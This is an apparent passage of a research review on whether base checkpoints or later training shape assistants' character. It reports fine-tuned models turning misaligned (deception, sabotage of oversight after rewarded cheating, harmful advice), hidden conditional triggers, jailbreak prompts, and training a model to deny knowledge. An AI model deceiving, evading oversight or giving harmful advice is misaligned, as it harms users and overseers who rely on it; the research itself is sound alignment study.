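A short calculation shows why the two methods differ. Suppose that a question has two answers, A and B, and that a share *q* of the training examples favour A. Supervised fine-tuning pulls p(A) towards *q*, whatever the model did before. DPO scores a model by how far it has moved from its starting point. Let D be the change in the log-odds of A against B since training began, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The average loss is

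```
−q·log σ(βD) − (1−q)·log σ(−βD)
```

This is lowest when σ(βD) = *q*, and therefore

```
log( p(A)/p(B) ) = log( p_start(A)/p_start(B) ) + (1/β)·log( q/(1−q) )
```

With balanced data, *q* is 0.5, the last term is zero, and the model keeps its original leaning. If β is 0.1 and a model starts out giving A 99% of the time, about 61% of the pairs must favour B before it gives A and B equally often.

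Like the reward formula, this describes where training would end if it ran to completion. It implies that a smaller β allows a larger shift, but Bhatia and colleagues found less drift in DPO when they lowered β. This is likely because a smaller β also weakens each DPO update, so their training probably stopped well short of the optimum.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, was even less dependable. When trained with it, some of Liu and colleagues' models never returned to an even split under any mixture of data. GRPO learns from differences in reward among several sampled answers, and there are no differences when a model always gives the same answer.

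The team also ran five sequences of these methods on three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and measured how far each finished model exaggerated the majority opinion in its training data. The sequence of methods mattered more than the base model, as the last-trainer view predicts. But the test questions were rewordings of ones in the training data, so these results show only that an operator can reliably overwrite the opinions it includes in that data. On questions the data didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once the data was more than about 70% one-sided.

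### Training a new persona into a finished assistant

*Open Character Training*, by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), is the most direct attempt to replace a whole character. They gave 11 personas to each of three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and loving ones, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice in helpful-looking replies.

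For each persona, the team wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous assistant is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The team gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer the in-character replies to its own.

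In the last stage, the partly trained model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, in response to prompts such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on these 12,000 texts. They used low-rank adapters in every stage.

To test whether the persona was more than an act, the team added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier predicted the persona from each reply. Models that had only a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) often returned to the usual helpful-assistant voice. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned models stayed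 in character most often.

In a second test, the original, untrained model gave the first reply, and the trained model then responded to the prompt "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-generated data, the scores were 0.79, 0.84 and 0.66.

The starting checkpoint therefore made some difference to how firmly a persona held, but less to what the persona was like. The team repeatedly offered each model a choice of two traits from a list of about 150, had GLM 4.5 Air judge which one the reply expressed, and ranked the traits by how often they won. Before training, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving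 persona.

Some of that convergence may come from the method. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the example replies for all three models and also judged the results, so it may have been detecting its own style. All three models began as finished assistants, so the experiment shows an operator replacing a developer's Assistant but can't show how much of the difference between the originals came from pretraining.

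The persona training also left some of Llama's earlier behavior unchanged. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama said it couldn't help, and the sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions declined too, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues describe this as changing manner more than content. None of those personas called for answering such a question, so the refusal Meta trained into Llama apparently survived because nobody had trained against it.

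### Siblings built on Llama 3.1

Models that different developers built on the same base offer a test outside the laboratory. Meta turned its Llama 3.1 base models into the Instruct versions, Ai2 made Tülu 3 from them, and Nous Research built its Hermes models on Llama 3.1. Lambert and colleagues ran all three families through the same safety tests. A higher score mostly means the model refused more of the harmful requests.

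| Model | Safety score, 70 billion parameters | Safety score, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Nous Research's Hermes 3 | 57.9 | 65.8 |
| Ai2's Tülu 3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

A gap of 30 points between two 70-billion-parameter models built on the same base is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes refusals. Which model scores higher also depends on the kind of request. On plainly harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, Tülu 3 70B scored 97.8 and Meta's model 80.6. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are written to talk a model out of its rules, Meta's model scored 80.0, Tülu 67.7 and Hermes 3 26.7. Ai2 used these tests while developing Tülu and had no separate set of safety tests for the finished models, so Tülu's scores are probably inflated.

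Lambert and colleagues describe the rival models at the 405-billion-parameter size as fine-tuned from the Llama base model, which had never been through Meta's assistant training. If that is right, Hermes 3 never had the Instruct version's refusals, so Nous did not remove Meta's safeguards but added fewer refusals than Meta had.

Nous's own benchmark, RefusalBench, contains 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusing raises the score. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a score of 21.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Hermes 4 405B scores 43.2 when it answers directly and 57.1 when it reasons first.

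Nous also trained a 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 from Qwen 3. Without reasoning, it scores 39.9, against 23.4 for Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B. Nous's training thus brought models from two unrelated families within four points of each other and far from the assistants made by the base models' developers. With reasoning, the gap between the two Hermes models grows to 17 points, with the Qwen-based model refusing less. The base model is only one possible cause of this gap, because the two models differ greatly in size and the smaller one had an extra round of training to shorten its reasoning. Each Hermes 4 model trained on 56 billion tokens, which is not a small, targeted dataset.

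The closest comparison for values covers one narrow bias. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether political claims on social media were true, and varied the job in the poster's profile to see whether models doubted a line cook more than a company vice-president making the same claim. Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 70B left this bias almost unchanged. Ai2's post-training of the same base model, which produced Tülu 3, increased doubt of people in lower-status jobs by about 0.8 percentage points. The increase was about 0.9 points for OLMo-2 32B, which shares post-training data with Tülu 3 but has a different base.

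This design is right for the question because one pair of models shares a base and another pair has similar later training. The bias tracked the later training, but the effect is tiny. When the profile gave the occupation in a labelled field instead of in a short biography, the increase appeared in Tülu 3 but not in OLMo-2. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which compares the base and chat versions of seven model families, also traces geopolitical bias to post-training.

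Comparisons of models built on the same base provide good evidence about refusals but little about other parts of character. No study appears to have measured tone, broader values or political positions like for like across Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Hermes. Teknium and colleagues report that Hermes 4 stays in character more readily and adds fewer disclaimers than other models, but they base this on reading sample replies, and their scores for writing and emotional intelligence don't include Llama 3.1 Instruct or Tülu.

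### Similar personalities from different labs

Assistants from competing companies often sound alike, which might suggest that the base model hardly matters. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) measured the similarity among nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They used Maiya and colleagues' two-trait test, with 144 traits and 10,256 trials per model. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.636 to 0.906.

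Nearly all the models favoured traits such as systematic and analytical, and all of them put foolish and sycophantic near the bottom. They disagreed most about traits in the middle of the ranking, such as poetic and playful, which is where most of the differences a user would call personality are. A high overall correlation is less striking than it seems, because any company selling an assistant would want it to be methodical and not foolish.

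Krishna and colleagues call the convergence "overdetermined", and each of the likely causes is compatible with the base model mattering. One is that developers pretrain on much of the same human writing, which would produce similar assistants even if pretraining alone determined character. Shared text is probably not the whole explanation, because Maiya and colleagues' three chat models, which also came from different labs, had an average correlation of only 0.44 before character training. However, those models were much smaller and may have chosen between traits less consistently.

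Shared targets are another cause. Developers want much the same assistant, test for similar faults and hire from overlapping pools of annotators. This fits the close agreement at the two ends of the ranking, and it is the explanation that most favours the last-trainer view. But it shows only that developers can reach a common target from different bases, not what would happen to traits that nobody aimed at.

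Models also learn from one another's outputs. The WildChat dataset includes GPT-3.5's replies, and Nous used DeepSeek's R1 model to write some of the answers in Hermes 4's training data. Two assistants with unrelated base models can therefore have learned from the same model.

A comparison within one company is more informative. Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which they think very probably shares a base model with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the claim rests on an industry analyst's report. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th in the ranking and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. The overall correlation between the two models was 0.831, lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two OpenAI models share a base, then on this test GPT-5.1 is closer to a competitor's model than to one built on the same base.

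## The view that later training selects a character the base already contains

Operators have built very different assistants from the same base model, and rival companies have built similar assistants from different base models. Both results make sense if a base model can already write as many different characters and later training mostly selects one of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the alignment research blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

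### The persona selection model

A network that continues a novel, a speech or a forum argument has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person wants. In one of the essay's examples, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and in the continuation he gives her a lukewarm reference. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves.

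Marks and colleagues credit this view to earlier work by Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2025).

The essay also gives a rule for predicting what training will do. Training on a reply to a prompt should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that reply. For example, a developer might want a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it doesn't know its instructions rewards a lie, so by this rule the Assistant should become more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it can't discuss them should not have that effect.

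In a stricter version, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, and each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, but it makes the reasoning easy to follow. For two characters, C and D, Bayes' rule gives

```
log( P(C | data)/P(D | data) ) = log( P(C)/P(D) ) + sum over examples of log( P(y | x, C)/P(y | x, D) )
```

The first term on the right comes from the starting checkpoint and the second from the operator's data. Suppose a careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, while a careless one and a malicious one each do so in 50%. Ten flawed programs in a row shift the odds against the careful programmer by a factor of 50 to the tenth power, or about 10^17, but they don't change the odds between the careless programmer and the malicious one. If one checkpoint starts with carelessness 99 times as likely as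 malice, and another with carelessness 9 times as likely, the same data will leave the first with a 1% chance of a malicious Assistant and the second with a 10% chance.

An operator's narrow dataset can therefore change traits the operator never mentioned, because the character it selects has other traits as well. The same dataset can have different side effects on different starting checkpoints. A checkpoint's starting odds for each character may reflect the developer's assistant training as much as the pretraining, as with the reward formula.

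### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found the best-known case of a narrow dataset with broad effects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users never asked for the flaws, and the replies never warned of them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

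Most answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions it registered in advance.

According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment because someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program may be malicious, and malicious people also do other harmful things. Two control datasets support this reading. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

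Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. They also found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o that they could use to raise or lower misalignment. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

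The rule works less well on a dataset from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model somehow perceives malign intent in such answers. That may be right, but few people asked to imagine someone with these tastes would have predicted a misaligned character.

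*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model is losing an old character more than acquiring a new one. Wang and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of this explanation. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of refusal training can't explain that result, although the helpful-only model had other assistant training that fine-tuning could have eroded.

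Wang and colleagues also tested more realistic data. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. An operator training a coding assistant has reason to check for both behaviors.

Stopping early can avoid some of these effects. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during training on insecure code and found that, in runs that ended in misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before becoming misaligned. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared before the models had learned most of the task. Late onset is compatible with Bayesian updating, since evidence for an unlikely character can accumulate before that character becomes likely enough to show.

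### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns from what a reply implies about the speaker, changing the request should change what the model learns. A careful programmer will write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, so in the formula above the code no longer counts as evidence that the speaker isn't careful. Inoculation prompting uses this idea by giving every training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is in use.

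Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each insecure-code training example. The trained models still wrote insecure code without the sentence, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%. The wording had to describe the behaviour. A sentence saying that users often ask for code did not reduce misaligned answers, even though it closely resembled one that did.

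A smaller experiment shows how selective the method can be. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had asked for capitals, 96% of the model's later replies to a neutral prompt were in Spanish without capitals. When the training prompts had asked for Spanish, 75% of the replies were in English with capitals, although the training data contained no English answers.

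Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In general, the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it protected the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the Qwen 2 7B base model didn't cheat under any of the instructions before training, apparently because it hadn't learned to follow them, and inoculation still reduced its cheating after training. This is hard to explain if the instruction works by changing what an obedient character would do.

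Inoculation can also leave the bad character in place for some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues reused the dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had similar classroom wording. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

Diluting the bad data can also leave misalignment that standard questions rarely reveal. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful replies, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate reached 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Wang and colleagues had found that further training on only 200 good examples could suppress misalignment. After 10,000 good examples, Dubiński and colleagues still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time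 with the code template, about ten times the rate without it. An operator who tests a derived model only with ordinary questions could miss this misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues think such models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. But the triggers don't always make sense as descriptions of a character. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the models later gave their name as Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, so the words that prompt shared with the training instruction seem to have mattered more than its meaning.

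### The same data on different models

Several studies have fine-tuned different models on the same data, and the side effects differed between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models from four families on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They scored how the models completed neutral sentence openings. After "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described an armed confrontation.

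Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed, and the other seven did with neither. Larger models tended to be more affected (the correlation between size and effect was 0.67). All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, so a weak dataset shows differences between models more clearly than a strong one.

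Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight chat models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They excluded test questions from the subject of the training data. Their score is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

```
score = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)
```

| Model | Average of all eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination |
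|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

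The side effects vary in kind as well as size. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same deception score, well above those of the two Qwen3 models, though all four have similar averages. This looks like a trait of the model family, but it could just as easily come from Google's assistant training as from its pretraining, because every model in the study began as a chat model. The deception scores should also be read with caution, because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of the test cases before the study's training.

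Some of the differences may be unrelated to character. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain errors. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the low-rank adapters changed the attention layers in only a quarter of it, so the training may barely have changed the relevant parts. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per combination and found no clear relationship with model size. However, their largest model has 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion.

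*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misalignment ranged from 16.67% to 35.00% across four models and three datasets, but training strengthened the same types of internal feature in every model, including features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. This suggests that the models already contained similar sets of characters, which is plausible because they probably share much of their pretraining text.

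Comparisons that hold pretraining fixed are better evidence that the starting checkpoint matters, but their results differ on how. Training on insecure code moved the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 by 3.74 points on Schreiber and Goldstein's ten-point scale and the base version by 1.82. The base version of Qwen3-30B became misaligned with one of two seeds, and the chat version with neither. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts.

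Tan and colleagues deliberately changed a starting checkpoint by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B that a character named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. The earlier association of German with Alice had limited the effect of the new data, although a similar test with capital letters in place of German gave a weaker result.

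*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea to safety. Some models went through midtraining designed to keep unsafe behaviour separate from ordinary conduct. After fine-tuning on risky advice, they gave misaligned answers outside the training subject 17% of the time, against 41% for comparison models. So a developer can reduce the side effects of an operator's fine-tuning data in advance, but not eliminate them.

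### Behaviour that the Assistant may not explain

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that don't look like those of any human character. Models that are good at advanced maths have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these behaviours to the limits of the underlying network, much as a character in a novel may get a fact wrong because the author did.

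That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and any other behaviour can be explained as a failure to portray one. The theory is easier to test when it predicts the side effects of a dataset before anyone has trained on it.

Other evidence in the essay shows that post-training does more than choose a character for the Assistant's replies, because the Assistant's preferences also affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user gave it a maths problem or asked it to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. In many variants of this test,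 the base model usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

This view leaves open whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour. At one extreme, the network would have its own aims and only play the part of the Assistant. At the other, it would be a neutral simulator, and all the goals would belong to the characters. Between these, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch from the Assistant to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, the product deceives its users even though neither the Assistant nor the other character is lying, and an operator who examined only the Assistant's honesty would find nothing wrong.

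### Long reinforcement learning

The case for selection is strongest when post-training is short. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that much longer post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour, since networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. This objection matters most for heavily retrained derivatives such as Composer 2.

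The authors reply that adapting an existing persona is usually the easiest way for a network to fit assistant training, since developers mostly reward things a helpful person might say. They add that the theory did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. They think the theory could become much less useful in future.

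Wang and colleagues' experiments with o3-mini offer some support for the reply. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona or the character from the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The trainers had supplied only a score, so the characters must have come from what the model already knew.

The 2026 evidence is mixed. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers respond much less to persona prompts than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. The reinforcement-learned models may have become less persona-like, as the objection predicts, but a model with one very stable persona would also ignore instructions to adopt another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that training strengthens some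 effects of persona prompts and weakens others, but most effects keep the same direction.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence against the objection. The study extracted directions for character traits from OLMo-3's activations early in pretraining and added them to later versions of the model. The directions still produced the same traits after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. But they may not be what shapes the model's behavior when no researcher adds them, and OLMo-3's reinforcement learning was probably short compared with what the largest developers now do.

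## Differences that survive identical training

When two derived models behave differently, both their starting checkpoints and their later training usually differ, so comparing them can't show which one caused the difference. A crossed design separates the two causes by training each of two starting checkpoints on each of two datasets, which produces four models. If models that share a checkpoint are more alike in some trait than models that share a dataset, the starting point matters more for that trait, and the opposite result means the later training matters more.

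*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to study cognitive biases, the regular errors of judgement that psychologists find in people. The team trained two pretrained models, Ai2's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in single questions and answers. Each combination was trained three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial values of the new weights. The table gives the average over the three seeds for three of the 32 biases. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

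| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (the wording of equivalent facts changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments (a believable conclusion makes an argument seem more logical) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias (bad news counts for more than good) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

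The framing effect depends on the checkpoint. Swapping OLMo for T5 changes the score by nearly 0.4, while swapping the datasets changes it by 0.05 at most. Negativity bias's apparent dependence on the dataset could easily be chance, since the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. A single bias is too noisy to settle the question, so the team compared all 32 together.

### Cognitive biases after a swap of datasets

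Earlier work had suggested that the last stage of training shapes a model's biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with answers. In one test, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so a consistent chooser should want the same prize both times. People often switch to the certain $3,000, which psychologists call the certainty effect. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on this bias, and a later version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.29 after.

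Tuning might have created these biases, or it might have brought out tendencies already present from pretraining. OLMo and T5 were suited to testing this because their published instruction-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo's version scored −0.32 and T5's scored 0.50, although both pretrained models had scored close to zero. After the swap, most of the OLMo models still leaned negative and most of the T5 models positive.

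To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers and measured the distances between the lists. They then calculated how well different groupings fitted, using the silhouette score. For one model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Its score is

```
(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)
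```

The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The team also repeated the calculation using a separate score for each test scenario instead of one average per bias.

| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
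| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by checkpoint fits best every time, but the groups overlap heavily. Measured by one score per bias, models from different checkpoints were only about 12% further apart than models from the same one. The team also used the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them. It implies that the checkpoint accounts for roughly 20% of the variation among the models, the instruction data for 13%, and a random grouping for 9%. The team's conclusion that the biases come mainly from pretraining is therefore too strong. The checkpoint mattered more than the data, but most of the variation came from chance or from the particular pairing of checkpoint and data.

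OLMo and T5 also differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger, and its architecture has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer. Either difference could produce a grouping by checkpoint. Both models were also weak before tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 scored 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The last column of the table partly addresses the objection about architecture, because the architectures of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are much more alike. Other groups had fully fine-tuned three models from each checkpoint on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best-fitting division would come up by chance one time in ten. The result agrees with the main experiment but can't reach significance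 at the usual 5% level.

The training method may also have weakened the datasets' influence. To save compute, the team trained OLMo and T5 with low-rank adapters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5 trained this way on Flan scored 0.10 on belief bias for valid arguments, against 0.50 for Google's fully trained version. Neither dataset was meant to change these biases. A dataset written to remove the framing effect might well have had more effect than the checkpoint, as Nous Research's training did on refusals in its Hermes models.

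### Agency and communion in reward models

A reward model should reflect the preferences of the people who supplied its training data, not leanings from its starting checkpoint. Christian and colleagues looked for such leanings in ten public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The models scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

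The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad themes. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

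The reversal is good evidence that the rankings reflect values, because a model that merely scored certain words highly would do so for both questions. Some of the other results lack this support. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, but they did so when asked about the worst thing as well as the best.

The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed in agency and communion by about 0.4 standard deviations on average (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

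In an earlier comparison, the same developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". Size may confound comparisons of the public models, since three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

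The team's comparison of the chat models behind these reward models deals with that problem. Let *p* be the probability that a Gemma chat model answers with a given word and *q* the probability that a Llama chat model does. The team scored each word by

```
½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)
```

The weight in front gives low scores to words that neither model is likely to produce. If a sensible answer has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, its score is 0.63. Junk text with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a much larger difference in logarithms, but its score is less than 0.00001.

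"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Both families therefore share the leaning, and it isn't limited to a few small models.

### How much further training closes the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. On Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, while the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher.

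More data narrowed the gap further. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma closed only at about 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with Llama had not closed at 106,000 pairs. On Skywork, that gap seemed to widen during training. The team tracked these runs mainly with one question about the greatest thing ever, and didn't report how the results varied between seeds. Because seeds mattered so much for cognitive biases, 100,000 pairs is better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold.

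The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. Another developer's pair of reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The developer had added a term to preserve each model's original ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the data also differed.

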